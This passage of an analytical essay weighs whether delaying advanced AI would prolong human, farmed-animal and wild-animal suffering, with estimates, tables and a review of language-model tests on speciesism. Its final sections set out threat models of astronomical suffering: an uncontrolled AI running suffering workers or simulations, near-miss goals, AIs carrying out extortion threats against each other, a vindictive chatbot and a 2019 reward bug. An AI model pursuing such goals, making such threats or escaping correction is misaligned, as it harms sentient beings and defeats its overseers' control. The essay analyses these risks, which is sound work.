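Slow trials matter only if they mean that AI no longer determines when relief comes. If human researchers would have found the treatment by 2042 anyway, the year's delay does not prolong these patients' suffering. The same is true if the treatment exists but a law keeps it from them, unless AI gets the law changed. Both cases reduce *R*, as does a delay that still lets narrower AI systems work on medicine.

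### Where relief already exists

Morphine is the best reason to think that *R* might be small. The World Health Organization has listed it as an essential medicine since 1977, and the Pan American Health Organization's *People with medical needs are “left behind in pain” reveals new report* describes it as effective and relatively cheap. Yet median consumption in high-income countries is between 5 and 63 times that in poorer ones. Low-income countries receive 0.03 per cent of the world's medical opioids, according to the Institute of Tropical Medicine.

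There is no shortage of the raw material. IDPC's *INCB recommends increased morphine production for palliative care* (2025) gives figures from the International Narcotics Control Board, which oversees the legal trade in such drugs. About 33,500 kilograms of morphine a year go directly to palliative care, and the board thinks every region would need at least 43,000 in total to reach a minimally adequate level. Manufacturers turn another 211,000 kilograms into codeine, more than twenty times the missing 9,500 kilograms.

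Rosa, Knaul and colleagues (2025), in *Towards opioid access without excess*, mainly blame policy for poor access to opioids. Governments restrict prescriptions because they worry about addiction. Drug companies earn little from generic morphine, so they prefer to sell patented opioids. Poorer countries often pay more for morphine than rich ones because they buy less of it. Some international schemes already let small countries buy together at good prices, but governments seldom use them.

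AI could help with some of this. A nurse in a rural clinic might prescribe morphine more safely if an AI system checked the dose. AI might well help to find a strong, non-addictive painkiller, which would remove the main reason for the restrictions. But its makers would probably patent it, and poor patients could then wait years for it to become as cheap as morphine is now. Health ministries have had nearly fifty years to buy morphine as an essential medicine, and it isn't obvious that they need AI to do so.

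Cluster headache is a more promising case for AI, because good treatments are lacking. Only about half of the patients who use the two main treatments, inhaled oxygen and drugs called triptans, find them very effective. Even here, the law limits treatment, because psilocybin, the active substance in magic mushrooms, is illegal in most countries. In small surveys, most patients who had tried it reported that it stopped their attacks.

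Poverty raises a similar problem. Giving poor people money works. Michael Walker, Edward Miguel and colleagues reported in 2025 that one-off payments of about $1,000 to poor households in rural Kenya had cut infant deaths by nearly half. Giving all 811 million extremely poor people the full $3 a day, on top of what they already have, would cost about $890 billion a year at American prices, well under one per cent of world output. Reaching the right people would add to the cost, particularly in war zones, but the world could afford it now and has not done it. A richer world might be more generous, or its extra wealth might go to the people who own the AI.

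Economic growth gives a stronger reason to expect AI to reduce poverty, because growth has lifted more people out of extreme poverty than aid has. The World Bank calculates that raising poor workers' earnings towards those of comparable workers who are not poor could cut poverty by nearly half. In the poorest economies, it expects the first gains to come from more productive farms and household businesses, which could plausibly use AI advice on seeds, prices and pests. But such advice is of limited use to families driven off their farms by conflict. Over half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is rising, and Mahler notes that conflict and weak governance are often the cause.

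Amodei is less confident about poverty than about medicine, and calls annual growth of 20 per cent in developing countries a dream scenario. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) claims that AI could let these countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided that their governments quickly improve electricity, internet access, skills and institutions. Poor countries have struggled with all four for decades. According to household surveys described in NL4WorldBank's *Investing in people, creating opportunities* (2026), the poorest people also still lack access to the digital tools they would need.

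### What AI has done so far

Rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal disease that scars the lungs, is one of the most advanced AI-designed drugs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the protein to attack and to design the molecule, and had a candidate drug in about 18 months. Testing it on people then took years. Zuojun Xu and colleagues published the results of a twelve-week trial with 71 patients in 2025. Patients' lung capacity rose by about 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by about 20 on a placebo. That is encouraging for people who otherwise grow steadily more breathless, but the drug needed larger trials before doctors could rely on it.

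A study of diagnosis in Nairobi is more relevant to people who lack good care. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025), working with OpenAI, examined nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics, where some clinicians had an AI assistant that warned them of possible mistakes. Those clinicians made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. But their patients were not clearly better off. In the group with the assistant, 3.8 per cent later said they did not feel better, against 4.3 per cent in the other group, and that difference could be due to chance.

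There is less evidence about incomes. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser based on GPT-4, a model from 2023. On average, it made no difference to their revenue or profits. Owners who were already doing well did about 15 per cent better, while those who were struggling did about 8 per cent worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems.

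All three results involve systems much weaker than the ones a delay would hold back, so we can't infer from them what AI that did most human intellectual work would achieve. They do suggest that relief comes well after the technical success, and that the people worst off may not be the first to benefit.

### A low and a high estimate for one year

Nobody has measured what share of the suffering could be relieved, so any figure is a guess. The most one can do is state the assumptions so that others can change them.

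For a low estimate, we can assume that laws, lack of money and weak health systems will still block relief in low- and middle-income countries despite AI. These countries have four fifths of the world's serious health-related suffering. If AI eventually ends a tenth of this suffering in rich countries, beyond what ordinary research would have ended by the same date, the relievable share is 2 per cent of the world total. For extreme poverty, the low estimate is zero, assuming that AI's economic benefits do not reach the poorest. A more pessimistic estimate could be negative, if AI took over work that poor countries now do for rich ones.

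A high estimate would assume that Amodei is right about medicine, the new treatments become cheap, and AI helps poor countries grow and govern themselves better. Even then, some suffering would continue in wars and under governments that refuse help, and ordinary progress would have ended some of the rest anyway. Half seems a reasonable upper figure for both illness and poverty.

The table applies these shares to the 2021 figure for suffering and the 2026 figure for poverty. The figures for days are based on the assumption that each person still suffers for about a hundred days, as in 2015.

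| What a one-year delay would prolong | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Relievable share of serious health-related suffering | 2% | 50% |
| People affected for another year | 1.5 million | 37 million |
| Days of suffering | about 150 million | about 3.6 billion |
| Relievable share of extreme poverty | 0% | 50% |
| People in extreme poverty for another year | 0 | about 405 million |

For pain, the low estimate is easier to believe, because so many people still go without morphine. For poverty, the high estimate is not absurd, because growth has lifted well over a billion people out of extreme poverty within four decades. A year's delay that prolongs 150 million days of serious suffering needs a very good justification, even if those days are only about one fiftieth of the total.

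These figures matter less to someone concerned only with agony, because many of the days in the table fall short of it and nobody has counted the days that reach it. That person would have to consider the worst conditions one by one. For some, such as cluster headache, the relievable share may be well above 2 per cent because the obstacle is partly a lack of good drugs. For the two-year slowdown, the figures roughly double. Multiplying them by fifty for a fifty-year moratorium would overstate the suffering prolonged if, as is probable, human researchers and ordinary growth ended some of it without AI in that time.

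## The animal suffering that a delay would prolong

AI might close factory farms or lead to more of them, so even whether it would reduce animal suffering is in dispute, whereas the main doubt about human suffering was how much AI would relieve. The effect on animals could matter more than everything AI does for human patients, because farms kill more than ten land animals a year for every person alive, and far more fish and shrimp.

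### Counting the animals

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which compiles United Nations data. That was 1.85 per cent more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87 per cent. The great majority were chickens. Such totals omit the male chicks that egg producers kill because they will never lay, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*. Green Queen, a trade publication, relays an estimate that 74 per cent of farmed land animals, or about 23 billion at any given time, live on factory farms.

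Fish are harder to count, because governments record them by weight. Fishcount, a project that estimates how many fish people kill, divides the tonnage of each species by the weight of a typical fish. That weight is uncertain, so the 2022 estimate for grass carp alone runs from 1.4 to 6.2 billion.

| Animals | Year | Killed in a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land animals | 2024 | 87.9 billion | Faunalytics |
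| Farmed fish | 2022 | 133 billion (86–181 billion) | Fishcount |
| Farmed crustaceans | 2022 | 630 billion (310–950 billion) | Fishcount |
| Wild fish | 2000–2019 | 1.1–2.2 trillion | Compassion in World Farming (2024) |

Most of the crustaceans are shrimps and prawns. The figures for farmed fish and crustaceans exclude those that die before slaughter. This is a serious omission for shrimp, because Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, finds that over half of farmed shrimp die before farmers consider them ready to kill. It also estimates that 230 billion shrimp are alive on farms at any time. A high proportion of the wild fish become feed for farmed animals, so farming is partly responsible for their deaths too.

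### From a count to hours of pain

Counting animals, like counting human deaths, ignores how much each one suffered. A chicken that lived comfortably counts the same as one that could barely walk. The Welfare Footprint Institute therefore estimates how long the average animal spends at each of four levels of pain, a term it also uses for fear, hunger and frustration. An animal can mostly ignore *annoying* pain. *Hurtful* pain is hard to ignore, though the animal still eats and forages. *Disabling* pain is continuously distressing and leaves no room for enjoyment. *Excruciating* pain, such as that of severe burns, is intolerable even for a few seconds.

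Researchers list the harms that animals suffer on a given kind of farm, such as lameness or heat stress, and divide each into stages. They use published studies to estimate how long each stage lasts and what proportion of that time an affected animal spends at each level of pain. Then they multiply by the share of animals affected. If a condition causes ten hours of disabling pain and 70 per cent of a flock gets it, the average is seven hours per bird. They add up the averages for all the harms to get a total per animal.

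Welfare Footprint Institute's *The Better Chicken Commitment* compares an ordinary fast-growing broiler (a chicken raised for meat), which reaches 2.5 kilograms in 42 days, with a slower breed that takes 56. It estimates that the slower breed, raised to somewhat better standards, has at least 33 fewer hours of disabling pain (the range is 13 to 53), a reduction of about 66 per cent. This implies that an ordinary broiler endures about 50 hours of disabling pain. By the same calculation, it also endures about 330 hours of hurtful pain and half a minute of excruciating pain. The most serious problem is lameness, which occurs because the bird's muscles grow faster than its bones. These figures are averages, and a bird that dies of ascites, in which fluid builds up in the abdomen, spends nearly 40 minutes in excruciating pain.

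People kill about 74 billion chickens a year, according to Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly*. If all of them lived like the ordinary broiler, they would spend 3.7 trillion hours a year in disabling pain. Chickens are awake for about 17 hours a day, so that is about 220 billion waking days, roughly thirty times the 7 billion days of serious health-related suffering among people. The two categories do not match exactly, and some chickens live better than this. Still, if a chicken's day of disabling pain is only a thirtieth as bad as a patient's day of serious suffering, broilers would suffer about as much in total as all those patients.

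The half-minute matters more to someone with a threshold like Crisp's. Across 74 billion birds, it adds up to about 75,000 years of excruciating pain annually, compared with 13,600 years for the worst cluster headaches.

The estimate of 50 hours could be wrong by a wide margin, though probably not by enough to make the suffering of broilers negligible. In Rethink Priorities' *Interrater reliability of the Cumulative Pain Framework*, three animal welfare scientists redid four of the Institute's chicken estimates from the same literature. Their ranges overlapped so little that a value inside one scientist's range was usually outside another's. The Institute's own estimates tended to be lower than theirs, so it does not seem to exaggerate. But the scientists agreed less about the severity of chronic problems than about the severity of sudden ones, and lameness is chronic. The Institute also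 lacks surveys of lameness from the United States, China and Brazil, which raise a large share of the world's chickens.

### How much fish, shrimp and insects count

Asterisk's *Yes, Shrimp Matter* reports that a review commissioned by the British government found strong evidence that decapods, which include shrimp and crabs, are sentient. British law now recognises them as sentient. If shrimp can suffer, we still need to estimate how much.

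Bob Fischer and colleagues tried to answer this in 2023 by estimating *welfare ranges*. An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst it can feel at any moment, compared with a human's, which they set at 1. They looked at behaviour and brain anatomy, and allowed for the chance that the animal feels nothing. The table multiplies some of their median estimates by the number of animals alive on farms. The insect counts come from Abraham Rowe's 2020 estimate, and the fish counts are for 2015.

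| Farmed animals | Alive at any time | Welfare range | Number × range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land animals on factory farms | 23 billion | 0.33 (chicken) | 7.6 billion |
| Fish | 73–180 billion | 0.089 (carp) | 6.5–16 billion |
| Shrimp | 230 billion | 0.031 | 7.1 billion |
| Insects | 79–94 billion | 0.013 (black soldier fly) | 1.0–1.2 billion |

The last column indicates how much these animals *could* suffer, and nobody has measured how much of that range a shrimp experiences in its life. The medians are also very uncertain. For shrimp, the researchers' 90 per cent interval runs from zero to slightly above the value for a human.

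On these medians, land animals make up more than a quarter of the total. They would make up about 5 per cent if every animal counted equally, and most of the total if animals were weighted by neuron count. Someone who has not chosen among these weights does not yet know which farms worry her most. The choice matters for her view of AI, because AI may affect chicken sheds and shrimp ponds differently.

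### Wild animals

Wild animals outnumber all of these. Corey Callaghan and colleagues estimated in 2021 that there are about 50 billion wild birds, and Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that there are about 20 quadrillion ants. Many species produce far more young than can survive, so many animals die soon after birth, often from hunger, disease or predators.

People can sometimes help wild animals, for example by leaving out bait containing rabies vaccine for foxes. But no current plan, with or without AI, would relieve more than a tiny part of wild animals' suffering. Advanced AI might eventually find safe ways to help. It might also speed up the destruction of habitats, which would harm the animals living there but reduce the number born later. Without some reason to expect a particular effect, the best working figure for the share of suffering that could be relieved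 is zero, however much wild animals suffer.

### How AI might end factory farming sooner

The most hopeful prediction is that AI will make meat from animals uncompetitive. Cultivated meat, grown from animal cells in tanks, would need no slaughter and hardly any animals, but it is expensive. David Humbird calculated in 2021 that even in a large plant, the raw cells would cost about $37 a kilogram to produce. AI could design cheaper nutrients for the cells or find cell lines that grow more densely. It could also improve the taste and texture of plant proteins. If such products became cheaper than chicken and as good to eat, many people who ignore moral arguments about meat might switch.

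Chicken is hard to compete with, though. Lewis Bollard, who directs grants for farm animal welfare, stressed in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how efficient factory farming has become. A lower price wouldn't guarantee that people switched, either. Jacob Peacock reviewed the evidence on plant-based meat in 2023 and concluded that most people would currently go on eating mainly animal meat even if plant-based meat matched it in price, taste and convenience. Politicians can also keep a cheaper product off the market. By the end of 2025, seven American states had banned or suspended the sale of cultivated meat, although hardly any was on sale.

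Wealth might also help because richer societies can afford to treat animals better. The European Union agreed in 1999 to ban battery cages, which give each hen less room than a sheet of A4 paper, and the ban took effect in 2012. Our World in Data's *Do better cages or cage-free environments really improve the lives of hens?* reports that hens in indoor cage-free systems spend 63 per cent less time in disabling pain than hens in battery cages, but nearly the same time in excruciating pain, about three minutes over a lifetime.

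These reforms raise the same doubt as morphine did. Farmers already know how to keep hens without cages and raise slower-growing chickens, but most producers have not paid the extra cost. Schuck-Paim, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *The Welfare Footprint Framework can help balance animal welfare with other food system priorities*, calculate that each extra dollar per kilogram spent on higher-welfare chicken meat spares the birds 15 to 100 hours of intense pain. Wealth has also changed which animals people eat. Cattle slaughter has fallen significantly in Europe, while chicken slaughter per person is rising slightly on every continent except Africa. Replacing the meat of one cow takes more than a hundred chickens, so a richer world could cause more suffering by eating chicken instead of beef.

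A more speculative hope is that AI systems will themselves give weight to animals. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models includes the welfare of non-human beings among the things they should consider. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also mentions non-human welfare in its discussion of risks. If governments and companies come to rely on AI for advice, systems that regularly point out harm to animals might gradually change policy.

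### How AI might enlarge it

Past improvements in farming technology give reason for pessimism. At 56 days old, a typical broiler weighed just under a kilogram in 1957, 1.8 kilograms in 1978 and 4.2 kilograms in 2005. Nearly 90 per cent of the increase in growth between the 1950s and the 1990s came from breeding. Chicken production became more efficient, but people now kill more than ten times as many chickens as in 1960, and each bird spends longer in worse pain. The Center on Long-Term Risk draws a broader parallel with the Industrial Revolution, which accelerated economic growth and also led to factory farming. In both cases, producers looked for cheaper meat and the price did not reflect the animals' pain, so animals could suffer more without anyone wanting them to.

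AI could further intensify animal farming by choosing breeding stock, adjusting feed and replacing workers. A pig farm in Ezhou, China, already occupies a 26-storey building with automated feeding. Cameras and microphones can detect sick animals early, which may well spare them pain. But if farmers can monitor more animals with fewer staff and lose fewer to disease, they can also profitably keep more animals or keep them closer together.

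Whether such changes reduce total pain depends on both the number of animals and how much pain each one feels. If monitoring cuts the average bird's pain by 10 per cent but cheaper meat raises the number of birds by 20 per cent, total pain rises by 8 per cent (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08).

The danger is probably greatest for small animals in young industries. Shrimp farmers lose over half their stock, so an AI system that kept more of it alive would make shrimp farming much more profitable. Insect farms already kill about a trillion animals a year, and *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033* notes that investors are putting billions of dollars into expanding them. High costs have held the industry back, and the French company Ÿnsect went into liquidation in December 2025 after raising around $600 million. Cheap automation might rescue companies like it. If it did, a delay to AI would prevent a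 great many insects from being born on farms, which matters only if insects can suffer.

### How language models treat animals

How much animal suffering a delay would prolong depends heavily on whether AI systems simply carry out people's existing preferences about meat. Researchers have begun to test this on language models, the systems behind chatbots.

Arturs Kanepajs and colleagues published AnimalHarmBench, a test for language models, in 2025. It contains 1,850 questions from the discussion site Reddit and 2,500 artificial ones that combine 50 kinds of animal with 50 situations. Other language models judged whether each answer would tend to increase or reduce harm to animals. The results varied significantly with the model, the animal and the situation. Since the technology does not fix how a model treats animals, developers could presumably improve it if they wanted to. However, the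 judges may miss the same harms as the models they assessed, because they are language models too.

In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Monika Jotautaitė and colleagues tested for prejudice more directly by giving models 1,003 statements that discriminate against animals because of their species. The models reliably identified the discrimination but rarely condemned it. Their answers to a psychological questionnaire showed slightly less prejudice than people's, but they chose to save one human over several animals more often than people did. They also often justified harm to farmed animals but refused to justify the same harm to other animals.

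That last result is the most worrying for anyone who hopes AI will end factory farming by persuading people, because the models seem to have learned society's exception for animals that people eat. The tests measure what models write, though, and a poultry company is more likely to ask a chatbot for cheaper feed or faster growth than for advice on whether to stay in business. A model could express great concern for chickens in one conversation and help to pack more of them into a shed in the next. We also can't tell from either study how the much more capable systems that a delay would hold back will behave.

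### What animal advocates say about a pause

Animal advocates disagree about pausing AI. The argument for hurrying is that billions of animals are in pain now and AI might help them. Some suffering-focused advocates reply that this argument holds only if the world after advanced AI will contain less suffering than today's, and if people could not use the extra time to make that world better. They suspect that these two claims conflict, because anyone who can predict the world after AI well enough to make the first should also be able to find a useful way to spend the time.

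The claims are compatible, however, because an economist might confidently predict that cultivated meat will become cheap without knowing how to influence what AI systems value. But the advocates are right that anyone who cites the animals now on farms as an argument against delay has to explain why AI would get them off farms.

People also disagree about how much advocates could achieve during a delay. Some think that concern for all sentient beings is spreading, especially among people who work in technology, and that more time would therefore give it more influence over AI. But the number of animals that people kill rises almost every year, and factory farming gives little reason to think that time alone brings moral progress.

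### When the relievable share is negative

If AI increased the suffering of farmed animals by a fifth and the increase lasted, the relievable share *R* would be −0.2. A one-year delay would then spare animals a fifth of the suffering they now endure in a year, so ongoing suffering would be a reason to support the delay.

An increase in animal suffering caused by AI would favour a delay only if it lasted. Suppose that AI makes farms 10 per cent worse for ten years and then makes them obsolete. A one-year delay would postpone the bad decade without shortening it, and animals would first spend an extra year on farms as they are now. The delay would prolong their suffering by a full year, just as it would if AI ended factory farming on arrival. So the eventual state of farming matters more to the case for delay than AI's first effects, unless those effects help to determine it.

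For a low estimate, we can assume that AI permanently adds as much production as ten years of growth at recent rates, and that the pain of each animal stays the same. Slaughter of land animals grew by 1.85 per cent in the latest year, or 20 per cent a decade. The number of farmed fish rose from 124 billion in 2019 to 133 billion in 2022, or roughly 25 per cent a decade. Production of farmed crustaceans is growing much faster, from 9.5 to 12.8 million tonnes in five years, or about 80 per cent a decade.

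In the high estimate, AI ends half of the suffering that would otherwise continue, because alternatives become cheaper than meat in much of the world and governments allow them. A complete end to animal farming is possible, but bans on alternatives and people's eating habits make that outcome too optimistic even for a high estimate.

| What a one-year delay would prolong | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
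| Relievable share for farmed land animals | −20% | 50% |
| Relievable share for farmed fish | −25% | 50% |
| Relievable share for farmed crustaceans | −80% | 50% |
| Relievable share for wild animals | 0% | 0% |
| Broilers' time in disabling pain | about −0.7 trillion hours | about 1.9 trillion hours |

A negative figure means that the delay would spare animals that much suffering. Both ends of the range for broilers are large compared with the human estimates. At 17 hours a day, 1.9 trillion hours is about 110 billion days, whereas a one-year delay would prolong serious illness in people by at most 3.6 billion days. For anyone who gives chickens more than a very small weight, the near-term harm of delay may therefore depend mainly on what they expect to happen to farms.

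Whether farmed animals count for or against delay can also depend on how she weighs one animal against another. Suppose she thinks the low and high estimates are equally likely and leaves insects aside. If she uses Fischer's median welfare ranges, the possible gains for land animals and fish outweigh the possible losses for shrimp, so farmed animals count against delay. If she gives every animal the same weight, the possible losses for shrimp outweigh those gains, so farmed animals count in favour of delay.

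## How badly chosen values could lead to astronomical suffering

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, reserves the term "s-risk" for suffering several orders of magnitude greater than today's, which excludes factory farming at its current scale. But he uses factory farming to show how an s-risk could arise as a side effect of producing something people want.

A civilisation that had spread into space could cause side effects like this on a much larger scale. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites Bostrom's estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a billion of them lived in agony, that star alone would have 10^16 victims, more than a million times the number of people now alive. A forecast that almost everyone in the future will be happy is therefore not very reassuring to someone who gives priority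 to preventing suffering.

Nearly every route to an s-risk requires space settlement or huge populations of digital minds. It also requires the values responsible to last long enough for the suffering to become astronomical, which is why lock-in matters so much. The routes differ in what those values are and how they lead to suffering.

### Minds used as tools

The standard toy example of a badly chosen goal is an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. It has no wish to hurt anyone, but it might still cause a great deal of suffering in four steps:

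1. The AI spreads into space, because more matter and energy mean more paperclips. This assumes that its goal is open-ended. An AI content with one full warehouse would not need other planets.
2. It builds huge numbers of robots and smaller AI systems to do its work. This assumes that simple, fixed machinery could not do most of it.
3. Some of these workers can suffer. This assumes that pain, or something like it, is an efficient way to make a machine learn and avoid damage.
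4. The AI lets them suffer, because preventing it would cost something and its goal gives it no reason to pay.

Many kinds of animals feel pain, which Sotala and Gloor take as a sign that it may be the simplest way to steer behaviour. That is some evidence for the third step, though evolution had to build on existing nervous systems and an engineer could start afresh. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik thinks that robots that avoid danger using roughly the same algorithms as animals would plausibly feel something like stress and fear. Switching off their physical pain might not be enough to prevent suffering, since an intelligent robot could also be distressed at failing in its task.

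Such workers may also feel little happiness. According to one psychological theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing, while joy encourages open-ended play, which builds skills and friendships that are useful later. An AI that gave its workers everything they needed for their jobs, and did not want them to gain any power of their own, might have a use for fear but not for joy. This is speculative, because the theory is about humans.

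The second step is probably the weakest. Tomasik himself suspects that once the factories were running, most of the work would be routine. He quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who points out that people need conscious attention mainly for unfamiliar tasks, so a system that has mastered everything might do without consciousness. In that case, most of a paperclip-making galaxy would be unfeeling machinery. But a few supervisors would have to deal with surprises, and the AI would probably keep doing science and preparing for rivals.

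An AI with badly chosen values might cause more suffering through its scientific research than through its factories. Bostrom has suggested that an AI could simulate human beings in enough detail for them to be conscious, put them through different situations to study their psychology, and then delete them. It might also simulate evolution on many planets to predict what other civilisations are like, and every run could contain millions of years of animals starving and eating one another. Tomasik thinks that brains and ecosystems may be too complex to study with simple models, in which case the AI would need many detailed runs.

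There is a limit to this, because an exact simulation of a planet would seem to require a computer at least as large as the planet. The AI would have to model most of the planet crudely and save the detail for what interested it, but that might well be the animals. Tomasik worries more about an uncontrolled AI's experiments than about its workers and internal components. He assigns 80 units of suffering to the experiments and 20 to the workers and components, though he calls these numbers made up.

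An AI might use suffering workers even if it cared about suffering. Sotala and Gloor imagine one that gives equal weight to happiness and suffering and takes Bostrom's argument about wasted stars literally. If designing painless robots would delay the settlement of space, it might send out robots that suffer instead.

Competition could have a similar effect with no single AI in charge. Bostrom describes an economy of brain emulations (digital copies of human minds) that work all the time, and notes that the happy ones might not be the most productive. If anxious emulations did better work, employers who preferred happy ones would go out of business. The economist Robin Hanson expects emulations to be generally happy despite the long hours. Sotala and Gloor answer that his prediction depends on profit and well-being happening to coincide.

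### The near miss

A near miss is an AI whose goals come close to human values but err in a way that produces suffering. Most possible goals have nothing to do with minds, so an AI with a random goal would be unlikely to aim for suffering. But if developers have trained an AI to care about suffering, a mistake can lead it to increase suffering instead. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites a low-stakes example from 2019, when OpenAI was training a language model to avoid text that people rated badly. Because of a bug, the model learned to produce as much of that text as possible, though the developers were in control.

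Values don't have to be completely reversed to cause suffering on this scale. In Tomasik's example, the designers want their AI to create vast numbers of happy simulated people. The AI leaves out some detail so that it can run more of them, and the imperfect copies develop mental disorders or go mad in surroundings that don't suit human minds. This outcome still meets the AI's goal as the AI understands it.

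Tomasik concludes that progress in safety research could first raise and then lower the risk that an AI accidentally creates suffering humans. If an AI's goals are completely random, this risk is near zero, because whatever it makes, such as paperclips, would be nothing like people. If its goals are close to human values and people keep control of it, the risk is also fairly low, because they should notice and fix the problem. The danger may be greatest in between, when researchers know enough to aim an AI near human values but not enough to keep it under control.

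In a simple model of the argument, let *a* be the probability that an AI's goals are close to human values but don't match them perfectly, and *c* the probability that people can still correct it. If the two are independent, the probability of an uncontrolled AI with nearly human values is *a*(1 − *c*). The table uses invented numbers to show how this risk changes with *a* and *c*.

| Safety research | *a* | *c* | *a*(1 − *c*) |
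|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| Middling | 80% | 30% | 56% |
| Good | 95% | 95% | about 5% |

The risk of a disastrous near miss is the last column multiplied by the share of near misses that produce suffering on a vast scale, which could be small. Gloor thinks most near misses would probably involve about as much suffering as an AI with random goals, though a few could be exceptionally bad. Poor safety research is also risky, since an AI with random goals could still fill the galaxy with suffering workers.

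The peak in the middle depends on researchers learning to aim an AI before they learn to control it. If they raised *c* to 95 per cent while *a* was still 10 per cent, the figure would drop from 9 to 0.5 per cent and then rise to only about 5 per cent as *a* improved. Tomasik's argument therefore makes the order of the discoveries important, but it is not a general case against safety research.

It also complicates campaigning for better values. Reducing Suffering, Tomasik's website, warns that promoting your values more successfully can make the future worse by those same values. Suppose advocates persuade developers to make an AI care about insects as well as people. If the AI is a near miss that harms the beings it was meant to help, it will also harm insects, which could far outnumber people.

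### Threats between powerful AI systems

If two powerful AI systems have different goals and only one cares about suffering, the other could threaten to create and torment trillions of minds unless its rival hands over territory. Giving in would avoid the suffering but invite more threats. If the rival refuses, the threatening AI may carry out its threat so that others believe its future threats.

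Threats between AIs could lead to astronomical suffering only if no system has defeated all the others and at least one cares about suffering, since otherwise the threat would be pointless. The threatening AI must also be able to convince its rival that it would carry out the threat, and the two must fail to reach a deal. Because the target must care about suffering, building one AI with good values does not remove this risk and could even create it.

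The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that very intelligent systems might carry out the threat even though a settlement would save resources that both could use. War is also wasteful, but rational parties fight for well-known reasons. Each may be unsure how strong or determined the other is and gamble, or they may have incompatible ideas of a fair division. AI systems might avoid some of these failures by revealing their plans in ways that human governments cannot. But they could also have trouble agreeing if rival companies trained them separately, with different standards for bargaining.

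Baumann adds that a war fought with advanced technology might be an s-risk even without such threats, partly because the combatants could suffer and partly because war encourages hatred and revenge.

### Cruel or fanatical people in control

A cruel ruler with an obedient AI would be more secure than past dictators, who depended on soldiers and officials who could turn against them. Tomasik points out that computers can reprogram their servants to want to obey. The regime might also outlast the ruler if the machines went on pursuing the same aims.

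Cruel people may also be more likely than others to seek such a position, and they may be good at gaining power. Psychologists have found that sadism tends to go together with psychopathy, narcissism and a readiness to manipulate others.

Fanaticism seems a more plausible motive than sadism for making trillions of victims suffer. The belief that heretics or criminals deserve to suffer has no natural limit, while it is less clear why even a sadist would want so many victims. Many people already think wrongdoers should suffer more than is necessary to deter or reform them. Sotala and Gloor imagine a society that keeps its criminals alive indefinitely in order to torture them. Even this would be an s-risk only if the punishments applied across a huge civilisation or the rulers made many copies of each victim.

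Baumann hopes that sadism will remain rare and that laws and social pressure will restrain it. That is reasonable as long as many people share power, but these safeguards offer little protection once a single person or group controls the most capable AI.

An AI could conceivably become vindictive even if its owner wasn't cruel. Competition during training might favour systems that punish their rivals, much as evolution may have favoured spite in people. A model could also pick up vengeful behaviour from human writing, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot appeared to do in 2023. But sending hostile messages is very different from having a lasting desire to cause pain, and developers have a strong commercial reason to train such behaviour out.

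### Permanent indifference to animals and digital minds

An AI that worked exactly as intended could also lead to astronomical suffering. Suppose it serves the values most people have now, which give little weight to farmed animals and hardly any to digital minds. If those values became permanent and civilisation then spread through space, people could use enormous numbers of sentient beings without anyone in power objecting. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning AI with "our current, flawed societal values and practices" could entrench today's moral blind spots.

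Entertainment is one example. A computer game player may kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents, which does no harm because they feel nothing. If future opponents could feel fear and pain, the victims might greatly outnumber the players. Nature lovers could do similar damage by stocking other planets with wildlife, which would repeat Earth's long history of hunger and predation there. In Tomasik's made-up numbers for a future shaped by human values, simulations that people value for their own sake account for 100 units of suffering and sadists for 15. He doesn't expect most such simulations to be terrible, but there could be a great many of them.

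West, whom Sotala and Gloor cite, takes the more hopeful view that people are "not evil, just lazy" and would abandon factory farms for an easier source of meat, just as machines reduced the demand for slaves. On this view, suffering should decline as technology improves, even if people's values stay the same.

The argument is weaker when a being's sentience is part of its appeal. Some game players might prefer opponents who really feel terror, and West accepts that such game worlds could cause suffering. Efficient methods are also not guaranteed to be painless. For example, chickens that grew faster made farming more efficient but still suffered.

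### Suffering that nobody comes to relieve

Not developing advanced AI could allow astronomical suffering on other planets. The Milky Way may have billions of planets that could support life. If animals live on some of them, they presumably starve, fall ill and eat one another as animals do here, and only a spacefaring civilisation could help them. Baumann uses the term *natural s-risk* for astronomical suffering that no powerful agent causes, and includes the risk that we fail to relieve it when we could. People also call this failure an *s-risk by omission*.

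An argument for AI on this ground assumes that there is suffering elsewhere and that our descendants could reach it, which rules out very distant galaxies because the expansion of the universe is carrying them away. It also assumes that our descendants would want to relieve that suffering and would know how to do so without making it worse.

Baumann finds natural s-risks less worrying than the others because nobody has seen any sign of alien life. That is fairly weak evidence about animals, since animals without technology would not send radio signals. People's willingness to help such animals is more doubtful. People do very little for wild animals on Earth, because they don't care, have other priorities or fear doing harm. AI could reduce that fear by improving our forecasts, but future settlers might still prefer to build their own cities or to leave nature undisturbed.

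If aliens who cared less about suffering were also spreading through space, our descendants might prevent some of the harm the aliens would do. But meeting them could equally lead to the kind of conflict that causes s-risks.

Gloor worries more about the suffering a spacefaring civilisation might cause than about the suffering it might fail to relieve. A rescue requires compassionate people, or an AI with compassionate values, to be firmly in control, whereas many mistakes can lead to harm. On present evidence, this seems right. Anyone able to travel to other planets to help their animals would also be able to cause new suffering there. Discovering animal life nearby would make the case for a rescue much stronger, but the rescuers would still have to be trustworthy.

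### Can machines suffer?

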